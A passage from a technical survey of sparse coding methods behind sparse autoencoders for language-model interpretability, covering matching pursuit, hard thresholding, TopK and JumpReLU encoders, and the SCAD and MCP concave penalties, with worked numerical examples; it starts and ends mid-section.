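4. Repeat until the code has the desired number of atoms.

The number of steps controls sparsity, so no L1 penalty is necessary. But matching pursuit has its own bias when atoms are correlated. Suppose two atoms have correlation 0.6 and the input is 5 times the first plus 2 times the second. The first atom's inner product with the input is 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2, so the algorithm chooses it with a coefficient of 6.2. The second atom's inner product with the remainder is 1.28. After two steps the coefficients are 6.2 and 1.28 instead of 5 and 2, because the first coefficient includes part of the second atom's contribution.

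Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy search, corrects this by refitting all the chosen atoms by least squares after every step, which gives 5 and 2 here. Exact least squares solutions are slow to compute on the chips that run language models, so Smith used gradient pursuit. It takes one gradient step of the best possible length towards the least squares solution and sets any negative coefficients to zero.

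On a one-layer model, gradient pursuit preserved more of the language model's performance than the trained encoders did with the same number of active latents. Part of the gain came from choosing different latents, since gradient pursuit also consistently did better than keeping the latents with the encoder's largest activations and refitting their values. For one latent that Smith examined closely, gradient pursuit and the encoder largely agreed on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated.

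The best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents, even when the search could use only about 20. A heavy L1 penalty therefore seems to damage the dictionary as well as the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same for ordinary SAEs in their pursuit experiments. Their best Gated dictionary was only slightly better than their best ordinary one, but it came from an SAE with about 20 to 30 active latents instead of about 100. The Gated SAE could therefore learn a good dictionary and a sparse encoder in the same training run.

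The main objection to pursuit is that a language model probably does not run an iterative search on its own activations, so it may never use features that only such a search can detect. Smith considered this less of a problem when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE, and saw no obvious difference in interpretability after inspecting a few features by hand. He still advised against replacing encoders with pursuit before a more detailed study.

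Later work also used pursuit during training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced MP-SAE, whose encoder runs matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates the guarantees for this encoder that each step leaves the residual at right angles to the atom just chosen and that, with unlimited steps, the reconstruction converges to the best one the dictionary allows. In the two-atom example, returning to the first atom would begin to correct its excess. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared several search algorithms on frozen SAE dictionaries. Orthogonal matching pursuit appeared more robust than two alternatives that choose many atoms at once, possibly because real activations are not exactly sparse.

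A better method of computing the coefficients cannot make up for a poor dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms per input. They kept the dictionaries of trained ReLU SAEs and solved the lasso separately for each input. With 3,072 atoms, the SAE had learned the dictionary almost perfectly, and solving the lasso raised the correlation between estimated and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98 and the share of variance explained from 0.66 to 0.89. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE had learned the dictionary poorly. The correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, and the share of variance explained fell slightly.

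In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion using inputs with new combinations of features. The same kind of solver was nearly perfect when given the true dictionary, but it could not close the gap when given the dictionary the SAE had learned. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the benefits of iterative encoders also depend on the task, and better reconstruction does not always improve results on other measures.

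### Refitting while the dictionary is learned

If shrunken activations lead to worse atoms, refitting after training comes too late to prevent this. Choi and colleagues therefore refit at every training step. Their method, ConSDL, solves the lasso for each input instead of using a learned encoder. It then refits the activations on the lasso's support without the penalty and uses the refitted values to update the dictionary. They cite Zou on the lasso's bias and earlier statistical work on refitting.

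They measured the effect of the refit on Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, adjusting λ so that the versions with and without it had a similar number of active atoms. Dead atoms are those that are never active. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from separate training runs.

| Version | λ | Active atoms | Variance explained | Dead atoms | Similarity across runs |
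|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso codes | 3.0 | 113 | 0.69 | 9,767 | 0.29 |
| Refitted codes | 1.5 | 108 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.84 |

Refitting would have raised the share of variance explained even with the same dictionary, but the other two improvements are in the dictionary itself. Without refitting, most atoms were useless, and reaching the same sparsity required twice the penalty, which shrinks the codes further.

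The refit made less difference on CLIP, a vision model, where neither version had dead atoms and the variance explained rose from 0.87 to 0.92. It also left thousands of near-duplicate atoms on both models. Choi and colleagues removed almost all of these with an extra penalty on similar atoms that are active together. Solving a lasso for every input increases the computation needed for training, and they have not yet tried the method on models with billions of parameters.

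### Correcting the magnitudes alone

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from correcting shrinkage. They trained ordinary SAEs on GELU-1L, froze them, and then learned a new multiplier and offset for each latent, applied to its activation when it is on. The resulting "baseline + rescale & shift" model has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but its encoder directions and atoms come from training with the ordinary L1 loss.

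The fixed multiplier and offset removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. They can't correct losses in magnitude that vary with the other active latents, so the test may understate what better magnitudes could achieve. But Gao and colleagues refitted the magnitudes on each input, which avoids this limitation, and the L1 SAEs still performed worse than the TopK SAEs.

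Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to better encoder and decoder directions, because the L1 penalty can also distort these during training. The selection of active latents may also play a part. Ordinary SAEs tend to have many weak activations that raise the number of active latents but contribute little to the reconstruction, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that simply removing these might close some of the gap.

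## Hard thresholding and its use in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

Refitting corrects the magnitudes after an L1 penalty has shrunk them. A penalty on the L0 count avoids this shrinkage because it adds the same amount for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size.

### The threshold under an L0 penalty

For a single atom with raw coefficient u, the problem is to minimise

½(u − z)² + λ·[z ≠ 0],

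where the bracket is 1 if z is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Setting z = 0 costs ½u². Among nonzero values the best is z = u, which removes the squared error and costs λ. The coefficient is therefore worth keeping if ½u² > λ:

z = u if |u| > √(2λ), and z = 0 otherwise.

This is hard thresholding. With λ = ½ the threshold is 1, and the running example's raw coefficients of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 5, 2, 0 and 0. The lasso with λ = 1 has the same threshold but returns 4, 1, 0 and 0. The L0 penalty doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps because its slope is zero at every nonzero z. All of its effect comes from its jump at zero.

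The L1 and L0 penalty strengths are on different scales. If every input doubles in length, λ must double for the L1 penalty and quadruple for the L0 penalty to keep the same support.

### Best subset selection

Best subset selection minimises ‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k. With orthonormal atoms, including an atom with raw coefficient u lowers the squared error by u², so the solution keeps the k raw coefficients with the largest magnitudes, which is again hard thresholding. In the running example, k = 2 gives 5, 2, 0 and 0. The L0 penalty gives the same result for any λ between 0.32 and 2.

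With correlated atoms, best subset selection has to fit whole subsets by least squares and compare their errors. In the earlier three-atom example, atoms 1 and 2 are at right angles and atom 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with each. If the input is 5 times atom 1 plus 2 times atom 2, atoms 1 and 2 fit it exactly, atoms 1 and 3 leave a squared error of 1.75, and atoms 2 and 3 leave 10.9. Best subset selection with k = 2 returns the true code of 5, 2 and 0, whereas the lasso with λ = 1 returned 3.57, 0.57 and 0.71.

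The penalty and the limit are also no longer interchangeable when atoms are correlated. Suppose two atoms have a correlation of 0.9 and the input is the first minus the second. Either atom alone removes only 5% of the input's squared length, while the two together remove all of it. No value of λ gives a code with exactly one active atom here, although k = 1 does.

### Iterative hard thresholding

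Since finding the best subset is NP-hard, practical methods approximate it. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, analysed one of the simplest:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. Compute the residual x − Dz and its inner product with every atom.
3. Multiply these inner products by a step size and add them to z.
4. Keep the k entries of z that are largest in magnitude and set the rest to zero.
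5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until z settles.

Steps 2 and 3 move z in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, and step 4 restores the limit on the number of nonzero entries. Unlike matching pursuit, the algorithm can drop an atom it chose earlier. A version for the L0 penalty replaces step 4 with a fixed threshold. Blumensath, Yaghoobi and Davies (2007) proved in *Iterative Hard Thresholding and L0 Regularisation* that this version converges to a local minimum of the penalised loss.

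Blumensath and Davies also proved that the version with a fixed k finds the right code if the atoms are close enough to orthonormal. Their condition covers every group of 3k atoms. After a suitable rescaling of the dictionary, the squared length of any weighted sum of such a group must lie between 7/8 and 1 times the sum of the squared weights. If the true code has at most k nonzero entries, its distance from the estimate after t steps is then at most

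2⁻ᵗ‖z‖ + 4‖e‖,

where z is the true code and e is the noise. Without noise, the bound halves at every step and the estimate converges to the true code. For a code as long as the one in the running example, √29 ≈ 5.39, and noise of length 0.1, six steps guarantee an error of at most 0.5.

For two atoms of length 1, the condition requires a correlation below 1/15, or about 0.067. About 13% of pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions exceed that limit, so the guarantee cannot cover an SAE dictionary with thousands of atoms. Blumensath and Davies add that in general nobody can compute whether a given matrix meets the condition, and that the only known way to build one that does is to generate it at random. Their *Normalised Iterative Hard Thresholding* (2009) studies the method on real problems where nobody knows whether the condition holds.

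The algorithm can still work when the guarantee does not apply. In tests on simulated and real genetic data, Keys and colleagues found that the variants it selected were more often causal than those the lasso selected. They expect it to find the right model when the variants are not strongly correlated and the true coefficients are not too small.

### Local optima and instability

The three-atom example shows how the algorithm can fail. The inner products of the input with the atoms are 5, 2 and 4.2. Atom 3 was not used to build the input, but it overlaps with both atoms that were, so its inner product is larger than atom 2's. With k = 2 and a step size of ½, the first step keeps atoms 1 and 3 and sets their coefficients to 2.5 and 2.1. Further steps converge to coefficients of 3.875, 0 and 1.875, the least squares fit on those two atoms. The residual then has an inner product of 0.875 with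 atom 2, so another step would give atom 2 a coefficient of half that. This is far below atom 3's 1.875, so atom 2 never replaces atom 3.

The true code is also a stopping point, because its residual is zero, but the algorithm does not reach it from z = 0. Cartis and Thompson (2013), in *A new and improved quantitative recovery analysis for iterative hard thresholding algorithms*, guarantee recovery under conditions that make the true code the only stopping point. Orthogonal matching pursuit happens to succeed in this example because, after it removes atom 1's contribution, the residual has an inner product of 2 with atom 2 and only 1.2 with atom 3.

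Exact best subset selection can't get stuck in a local optimum, but it is still unstable, which was Tibshirani's objection. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, points out that changing a single measurement can greatly alter the chosen subset. With orthonormal atoms, this instability comes from the hard-thresholding function's jump at the threshold.

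Breiman was concerned with how instability harms prediction. He compared the error of the model an analyst would choose by cross-validation or a similar method with the error of the best model in the same sequence, which the analyst could identify only with unlimited test data. The gap was considerably larger for subset selection than for ridge regression. Subset selection's best model was often better than ridge's, but its chosen model predicted less accurately because instability made the best one hard to find.

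His remedy was to add noise to the responses many times, repeat the selection each time and average the results. This smooths out the jump but loses the sparsity. In the running example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the raw coefficients and applying a threshold of 1 gives averages of 5, 2, 0.18 and 0.0002.

### One proximal step gives three encoders

The encoders of the main SAE designs correspond to a single step of these algorithms. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues derived the ReLU encoder from one proximal gradient step starting at z = 0. That step computes the raw coefficients u = Dᵀ(x − b) and then finds the code that minimises ½‖u − z‖² plus the penalty. Their lemma gives the result for three penalties, all restricted to nonnegative codes:

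| Penalty or limit | Entry of the new code | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| λ‖z‖₁ | max(u − λ, 0) | ReLU with its offset lowered by λ |
| λ‖z‖₀ | u if u ≥ √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| ‖z‖₀ ≤ k | max(u, 0) for the k largest entries of u, otherwise 0 | TopK |

Both penalties are sums over the entries, so each entry can be solved for separately. The L1 norm gives the nonnegative soft threshold derived earlier. For the L0 count, a negative u gives z = 0, since any positive z would increase both terms. A positive u leaves a choice between z = 0, with error ½u², and z = u, with penalty λ. For the limit of k nonzero entries, if the support is known, the best value of each entry on it is max(u, 0), which lowers the error by ½max(u, 0)². The best support therefore consists of the k largest entries of u.

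A TopK encoder with W = Dᵀ is thus the first step of iterative hard thresholding, restricted to nonnegative codes. If the atoms are orthonormal, one step is enough. In the three-atom example, the encoder wrongly selects atoms 1 and 3, and further iterations never correct this mistake. A trained encoder can avoid some mistakes of this kind because W need not equal Dᵀ, but the lemma does not show that it finds the best subset.

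Zhu and colleagues also use the lemma to explain why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs perform better than ReLU SAEs. They treat the plain ReLU as the case where the L1 penalty's λ approaches zero, which makes sparsity weaker. This explanation is doubtful because a trained ReLU encoder has an offset for each latent that can replace −λ, as they note in their proof. A ReLU SAE can be as sparse as the others, but it then shrinks the activations.

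### From k-sparse autoencoders to TopK

Makhzani and Frey (2013) explicitly linked the first of these designs to iterative hard thresholding. Their autoencoder, introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, computes Wᵀx plus an offset, keeps the k largest entries and decodes them with the same matrix W. They cite Blumensath and Davies and start from a variant by Maleki that alternates between choosing the support as in iterative hard thresholding and solving for the coefficients on that support by least squares. The k-sparse autoencoder chooses the support once and replaces the least squares solution with a gradient step on the weights.

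Makhzani and Frey proved when one step is enough to find the support. Let μ be the largest correlation between any two atoms, and let the true code have k positive entries and no noise. The k largest inner products identify the right atoms if

kμ ≤ (smallest entry)/(2 × largest entry).

For a code with entries 5 and 2, this requires μ ≤ 0.1, but the three-atom example has μ = 0.6. For 20 equal activations it requires μ ≤ 0.025, which is nearly the same as Zhao and Yu's limit for the lasso and just as unattainable for an SAE's dictionary. Makhzani and Frey argue that training must produce a dictionary with low enough correlations because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct its inputs. Good reconstruction doesn't imply this, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the wrong atoms can also reconstruct the inputs well. They tested the autoencoder by how well its codes helped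 to classify images, which doesn't show whether it found the right support.

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, arrived at hard thresholding from a different problem. They noticed that the offsets of trained autoencoders tend to become strongly negative, and attributed this to the two roles of each hidden unit. The unit determines whether its weight vector is used in the reconstruction, and it also supplies the vector's coefficient. A negative offset helps with selection but distorts the coefficient.

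The distortion appears in a single unit whose encoder and decoder weights are both 1 and whose offset is −1. The unit reconstructs every input above 1 as too small by 1, as soft thresholding does. Raising both weights to 1.2 makes the reconstruction exact at an input of about 2.7, but an input of 2 becomes 1.68 and an input of 5 becomes 6. Without the offset, weights of 1 reproduce every positive input exactly. Konda and colleagues proved a general version of this result and concluded that negative offsets make it hard for several units to jointly represent a high-dimensional region.

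Their solution was an activation they called truncated rectified, or TRec, which returns the unit's input if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. They describe it as a hard-thresholding operator and cite signal-processing work for the term. In most experiments the threshold was 1, which would turn the running example into 5, 2, 0 and 0. They used TRec only in training and classified images with a plain ReLU with no offset, which would return all four raw coefficients. They wanted sparsity to shape the features but did not need it in the final code. The benefit for classification was small, with a best accuracy of 64.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 63.9% for an older type of autoencoder.

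Gao and colleagues applied the k-sparse autoencoder to language models in 2024 as the TopK SAE. It has separate encoder and decoder matrices, and its main loss is the squared error alone. Gao and colleagues credit Makhzani and Frey with the design and Tibshirani with the discovery of L1 shrinkage, but do not cite Blumensath and Davies. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at the same average number of active latents, and the gap widened as the number of latents grew. This agrees with their refitting test, in which TopK codes showed no shrinkage.

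The fixed k is a limitation, because a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. Gao and colleagues would prefer to limit the average number of active latents. They tried replacing TopK after training with one threshold for all latents, so that the number could vary between inputs. This worked as well as TopK if the threshold left fewer active latents than in training, but worse if it left more. Training on two values of k at once largely removed the difference.

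They also found that hard thresholding can help an SAE trained with an L1 penalty. Training with a weak penalty and then keeping only the largest activations sometimes worked better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. The weak penalty shrinks the activations less, and the cut-off applied afterwards leaves the remaining activations unchanged.

### Training through the jump

A hard threshold gives gradient descent no information about selection. If a latent is off, a slight change in its weights usually leaves it off and the loss unchanged. If it is on, the gradient improves its magnitude but does not register that switching it off would make the code sparser. The designs handle this in different ways:

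| Design | What decides whether a latent is active | How training handles the jump |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse autoencoder, TopK SAE | Its rank among the latents | Gradients pass only through the selected latents, and the ranks change as the weights do |
| Zero-bias autoencoder | A fixed threshold | Training ignores the jump |
| Gated SAE | A separate gate value | An L1 loss trains the gate |
| JumpReLU SAE | A learned threshold for each latent | An approximate gradient trains the threshold |

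In the k-sparse and TopK designs, a latent that is never among the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and may stay inactive permanently. Makhzani and Frey therefore started training with a large k, such as 100, and gradually lowered it to 15. Gao and colleagues added a loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

The JumpReLU SAE is the closest match to the L0 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own positive threshold θ and minimised

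‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₀.

For any single input, raising θ slightly almost never changes anything, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero. The average over all inputs does change smoothly, because a few inputs have encoder outputs that fall between the old threshold and the new one. On those inputs the latent switches off, which saves α and usually increases the squared error. The slope of the average loss is

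p(θ) · (E − α),

where p(θ) is the density of the latent's encoder outputs at the threshold and E is the average increase in squared error when a latent at the threshold switches off. If E is below α, raising the threshold lowers the loss.

With orthonormal atoms and an encoder that returns the raw coefficients, switching off a latent whose value is θ increases the squared error by θ². The slope of the loss is then zero at θ = √α. This loss has no factor of ½, so α corresponds to 2λ and the learned threshold equals the hard threshold, √(2λ). With correlated atoms, the increase in error also depends on which other latents are active, so the single threshold learned for each latent is right only on average.

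Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from the inputs whose encoder outputs fall within a narrow window around θ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. They used a width of 0.001, after scaling the language model's activations to a mean squared length of 1. The technique is a straight-through estimator, which replaces a gradient that is zero or undefined with a usable one.

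The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights and the dictionary get gradients only from the reconstruction error, so the penalty does not directly push them to make activations smaller.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the language model's performance better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

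The paper credits the activation's name to a 2019 method for defending networks against adversarial attacks and its form to Konda and colleagues. It cites Mallat and Zhang, and Olshausen and Field, for dictionary learning, but it cites neither the lasso nor iterative hard thresholding. The derivation of θ = √(2λ) from the L0 penalty therefore came a year later, from Zhu and colleagues. Other researchers have since adopted the design, including in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which uses JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0 penalty to compare SAE features with neurons as units of analysis.

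Later comparisons suggest that the choice between a threshold and a fixed k matters little. Zhu and colleagues scored both kinds of autoencoder on six tasks at two layers of each of four language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores typically differed by about 0.02 and never by more than 0.08.

### Signed codes

Hard thresholding in statistics keeps large coefficients, whether positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues restored this property in AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations of either sign that are largest in magnitude. AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the same 48 comparisons. They attribute this result to latents that represent a pair of opposites with one atom.

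In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested a related design with a threshold on each side of zero. The thresholds decide only whether a latent is active and in which direction, so they do not shrink its value. As in the Gated SAE, a separate loss trains the selection, and removing that loss left 98% of the latents dead. At about 64 active latents per input, their SAE reconstructed about as well as a Gated SAE with twice as many latents, and far fewer of its latents were dead.

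The results of Wieciech and colleagues cast doubt on the explanation in terms of opposites. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from examined its positive and negative sides, and for every design tested, they rarely found meanings they could name as opposites. A signed latent may therefore often save space by storing two unrelated features in opposite directions along one atom.

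## Concave penalties: SCAD, MCP and their counterparts in sparse autoencoders

Hard thresholding removes shrinkage, but its estimates jump at the threshold. A concave penalty is a compromise between the L1 and L0 penalties. It is as steep as the L1 penalty near zero, so it still sets small coefficients to zero. But it flattens as the coefficient grows, so it shrinks large ones little or not at all.

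### Three demands on a penalty

Fan and Li asked for a penalty whose estimates have three properties:

- Sparsity: small raw coefficients become exactly zero.
- Continuity: a small change in the data never makes an estimate jump.
- Near-unbiasedness: large coefficients keep roughly their raw values.

The slope of the penalty determines all three. For one atom with a positive raw coefficient u, the problem is to minimise ½(u − z)² + p(z). At a nonzero minimum the slopes cancel, which gives

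u = z + p′(z).

The penalty therefore shrinks the estimate by exactly p′(z), its own slope at that point.

The L1 penalty meets the first two requirements because z + p′(z) rises steadily from λ. It fails the third because its slope, p′(z), never falls.

Hard thresholding fails the second requirement. It results from the L0 penalty, and also from a penalty whose slope falls linearly from λ at z = 0 to zero at z = λ. With this second penalty, z + p′(z) equals λ throughout that range. When u is exactly λ, all estimates between 0 and λ are equally good, and when u is slightly larger, the estimate is above λ.

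To meet all three requirements with a threshold of λ, a penalty must have a slope that starts at λ and eventually reaches zero, but falls by less than 1 for each unit increase in z. Shrinkage therefore cannot stop until z is larger than λ.

### SCAD and MCP

Fan and Li's own proposal was the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty, or SCAD. Its slope stays at λ until z = λ and then falls in a straight line to zero at z = aλ, where a is a number above 2. In 2010 Zhang proposed the minimax concave penalty, or MCP, whose slope starts falling at once and reaches zero at z = γλ, with γ above 1. (This γ has nothing to do with the reconstruction bias of the same name.) Breheny gives the formulas for both, shown here for positive coefficients:

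| Penalty | Range of z | p(z) | Slope p′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAD | up to λ | λz | λ |
| SCAD | λ to aλ | (2aλz − z² − λ²)/(2(a − 1)) | (aλ − z)/(a − 1) |
| SCAD | above aλ | (a + 1)λ²/2 | 0 |
| MCP | up to γλ | λz − z²/(2γ) | λ − z/γ |
| MCP | above γλ | γλ²/2 | 0 |

*Perfect reconstruction of sparse signals with piecewise continuous nonconvex penalties* (2019) describes SCAD as an L1 penalty for small values and an L0 penalty for large ones, with a quadratic curve joining them. Solving u = z + p′(z) in each range gives the thresholding rules:

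| Penalty | Range of u | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SCAD | up to 2λ | max(u − λ, 0) |
| SCAD | 2λ to aλ | ((a − 1)u − aλ)/(a − 2) |
| SCAD | above aλ | u |
| MCP | up to γλ | max(u − λ, 0) · γ/(γ − 1) |
| MCP | above γλ | u |

In the running example, with λ = 1, SCAD with a = 3.7 turns the raw coefficients 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 into 5, 1, 0 and 0. MCP with γ = 3 gives 5, 1.5, 0 and 0. Both leave the largest coefficient unchanged. SCAD shrinks the second as much as the lasso does, while MCP shrinks it half as much.

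The value 3.7 comes from a calculation by Fan and Li. They assumed that the true coefficients follow a normal distribution with variance aλ, set λ to the universal threshold and looked for the a that minimized expected squared error. With fewer than 100 coefficients, the best value was about 3.7, though the error depended little on a. In their simulations, 3.7 also worked about as well as choosing a from the data.

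The size at which shrinkage stops depends on λ. With 1,000 predictors and noise of standard deviation 1, the universal threshold gives λ = 3.72, and SCAD stops shrinking coefficients only above 13.8. It shrinks a raw coefficient of 10 to 7.8, while MCP with γ = 3 shrinks it to 9.4.

### The least concave penalty

The faster a penalty's slope falls, the more likely the penalty is to create several local minima. Breheny measures this by the maximum concavity κ, the fastest rate at which the slope falls. Zhang's MCP is minimax in the sense that it has the smallest κ of all smooth penalties whose slope starts at λ and is zero from γλ onwards. Any such slope has to fall by λ over a distance of γλ, so κ is at least the average rate, 1/γ. MCP's slope falls at a constant rate, so its κ is exactly 1/γ. SCAD's slope stays at λ until the coefficient's magnitude reaches λ, then falls at a constant rate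 to zero at aλ, so its κ is 1/(a − 1). If both penalties become flat at 3λ, κ is 1/3 for MCP and 1/2 for SCAD.

Changing γ moves MCP between soft and hard thresholding. With λ = 1, a raw coefficient of 2 becomes 1.25 at γ = 5, 1.5 at γ = 3 and 2 at γ = 2 or below. As γ grows, the estimate approaches the lasso's value of 1, and as γ approaches 1, the rule becomes hard thresholding. SCAD does not approach hard thresholding. As a approaches 2, it soft-thresholds coefficients up to 2λ and leaves larger ones unchanged, so the estimate jumps from λ to 2λ. Breheny notes that a smaller γ reduces bias but makes the estimates more variable.

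Fan and Li tested SCAD on simulated regressions with eight correlated predictors, three of which had nonzero coefficients (3, 1.5 and 2). The table gives the median error of the fitted model as a percentage of the least squares error, over 100 data sets.

| Method | 40 measurements, noise 3 | 40 measurements, noise 1 | 60 measurements, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 63 | 63 | 65 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 69 | 47 | 44 |
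| Best subset selection | 68 | 54 | 46 |
| Least squares on the true predictors | 33 | 33 | 30 |

The lasso did best when noise was high, which fits the earlier finding that shrinkage helps with weak signals. With less noise, SCAD was clearly better, and it set an average of 4.3 to 4.4 of the five truly zero coefficients to zero, compared with about 3.5 for the lasso.

### The oracle property

The last row of the table shows what an analyst could achieve by knowing the support in advance. Fan and Li proved that SCAD reaches this standard in large samples. To state the result in the convention used here, rescale each predictor to length 1. The noise in a raw coefficient then stays the same size as the number of measurements n grows, while the true nonzero coefficients grow like √n. Let the number of predictors stay fixed, and let λ grow without limit but more slowly than √n. Under standard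 conditions, SCAD's loss then has a local minimum near the true coefficients with two properties:

1. With probability approaching one, every coefficient whose true value is zero gets an estimate of exactly zero.
2. The estimates of the nonzero coefficients have the same limiting normal distribution as an efficient estimate, here least squares, that uses only the true predictors.

As λ grows, noise eventually stops passing the threshold. The true coefficients grow faster than λ, so they eventually exceed aλ, where the penalty is flat and doesn't shrink them. The lasso cannot both exclude the noise and leave the true coefficients unshrunk at the same λ, because it subtracts λ from the true coefficients too.

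Leeb and Pötscher object that the theorem describes one fixed set of coefficients as n grows. In *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007), they ask how large the error can be at a given n when the true coefficients may take any value. The title refers to an estimator devised by Joseph Hodges, which Fan and Li had already mentioned as an analogy. Hodges estimated the mean of n measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 by their average, but used zero if the average was below n^(−1/4) in magnitude.

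With 10,000 measurements, the average has a standard error of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. The rule nearly always returns exactly 0 if the true mean is 0, and it leaves the average unchanged if the true mean is 1. But if the true mean is 0.08, which is eight standard errors from zero, the rule returns 0 about 98% of the time, and its expected squared error is about 63 times that of the plain average. More data makes the worst case worse, because the threshold shrinks more slowly than the standard error. As n grows, the worst mean lies more standard errors from zero, and the error ratio there grows roughly like √n.

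Leeb and Pötscher proved that every estimator with the first of the two properties has this problem. Its worst-case squared error, multiplied by n, grows without limit as n increases, whereas that of least squares stays bounded. The proof compares a data set whose true coefficients are all zero with one whose coefficients are a fixed number of standard errors from zero. The two overlap too much for any method to tell them apart reliably. In large samples, an estimator that almost always returns zero on the first must therefore almost always return zero on the second, where its error is the whole coefficient. The fixed number of standard errors can be arbitrarily large, so the scaled error has no upper limit. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) proves a stronger version for Hodges-type estimators under weaker conditions.

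They also repeated Fan and Li's simulation, but set the five coefficients that were originally zero to either zero or small values. SCAD beat least squares when those coefficients were exactly zero or large, but did poorly in between. At worst, its error was about twice that of least squares with 60 measurements and about three times with 960. When they let λ grow too slowly for the oracle property to hold, the worst ratio was still about two but no longer rose with the number of measurements.

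Leeb and Pötscher call the oracle property highly misleading as a guide to performance. They still expect shrinkage to help when there are many predictors relative to the amount of data. Their result does not favour the lasso over concave penalties, because at the same λ the lasso sets coefficients near the threshold to zero just as often.

### Correlated atoms and local minima

Concave penalties can prevent some of the selection mistakes that shrinkage causes. In the three-atom example with true coefficients 5, 2 and 0, the lasso selects the third atom at every λ small enough to keep the first two. MCP with λ = 1 and γ = 3 has a local minimum at 5, 1.5 and 0. The residual there is 0.5 times atom 2, and its inner product with atom 3 is 0.3. The third atom is not selected because this is below λ.

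However, the loss may have other local minima. Suppose two atoms have a correlation of 0.9 and the input is 2.63 times their sum, so that its inner product with each is 5. The lasso with λ = 1 gives each atom a coefficient of 2.1. MCP with the same λ and γ = 3 has one local minimum at (5, 0) and another at (0, 5), with the same loss. At each minimum, the inactive atom's inner product with the residual is only 0.5, below the λ = 1 needed to activate it. The algorithm's starting point therefore determines which atom it selects.

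This cannot happen if every weighted sum of the atoms has a squared length greater than κ, the maximum concavity, times the sum of the squared weights. The squared error then curves upwards faster than the penalty curves downwards, so the whole loss is convex and has a single minimum. For two atoms, the condition is that 1 minus their correlation exceeds κ. MCP with γ = 3 has κ = 1/3, so it meets this condition when the correlation is below 2/3.

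An overcomplete dictionary cannot meet this condition, because its atoms are linearly dependent. But if every group of 2k atoms meets it, the loss has at most one local minimum with k or fewer active atoms, because any two such minima would lie in a single group on which the loss is convex. A typical group of 40 random directions in 512 dimensions meets the condition for MCP with γ = 3, but a dictionary of thousands of overlapping atoms may contain groups that do not.

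Fan and Li's algorithm approximates the penalty around the current estimate by a parabola, which turns each step into a ridge regression with a different penalty for each coefficient. They argue that a few steps are enough from a good initial estimate, and suggest starting from the least squares fit if the model does not have too many predictors. A drawback is that once a coefficient reaches zero, it stays there. Approximating the penalty by a straight line instead gives a reweighted lasso.

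Both penalties can yield the oracle solution when the signals are strong. Breheny simulated 200 measurements of 1,000 predictors, only four of which had nonzero coefficients (4, 2, −4 and −2). Over a range of λ, the MCP and SCAD estimates stayed constant and equalled the least-squares estimates from a model with those four predictors alone.

### Falling slopes in sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding used penalties with falling slopes before it used the lasso. Bengio and colleagues describe the Student-t penalty, log(1 + z²), from Olshausen and Field's 1996 work. Its slope, 2z/(1 + z²), falls towards zero for large activations, but it is also zero at z = 0, so the penalty makes small activations smaller without making them exactly zero. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) uses MCP to reduce bias when pruning groups of a network's weights.

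In 2024, researchers tried four other falling-slope penalties on SAE activations. The table compares them with the L1 penalty in the running example. Each penalty has a threshold of 1, and each code is the exact minimizer for orthonormal atoms. The last column gives the value an activation jumps to when it crosses the threshold.

| Penalty | Slope | Code for 5, 2, 0.8, 0.3 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
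| L1: λz | λ | 4, 1, 0, 0 | none |
| Tanh: (λ/B) tanh(Bz), B = 1 | λ(1 − tanh²(Bz)) | 5.00, 1.92, 0, 0 | none |
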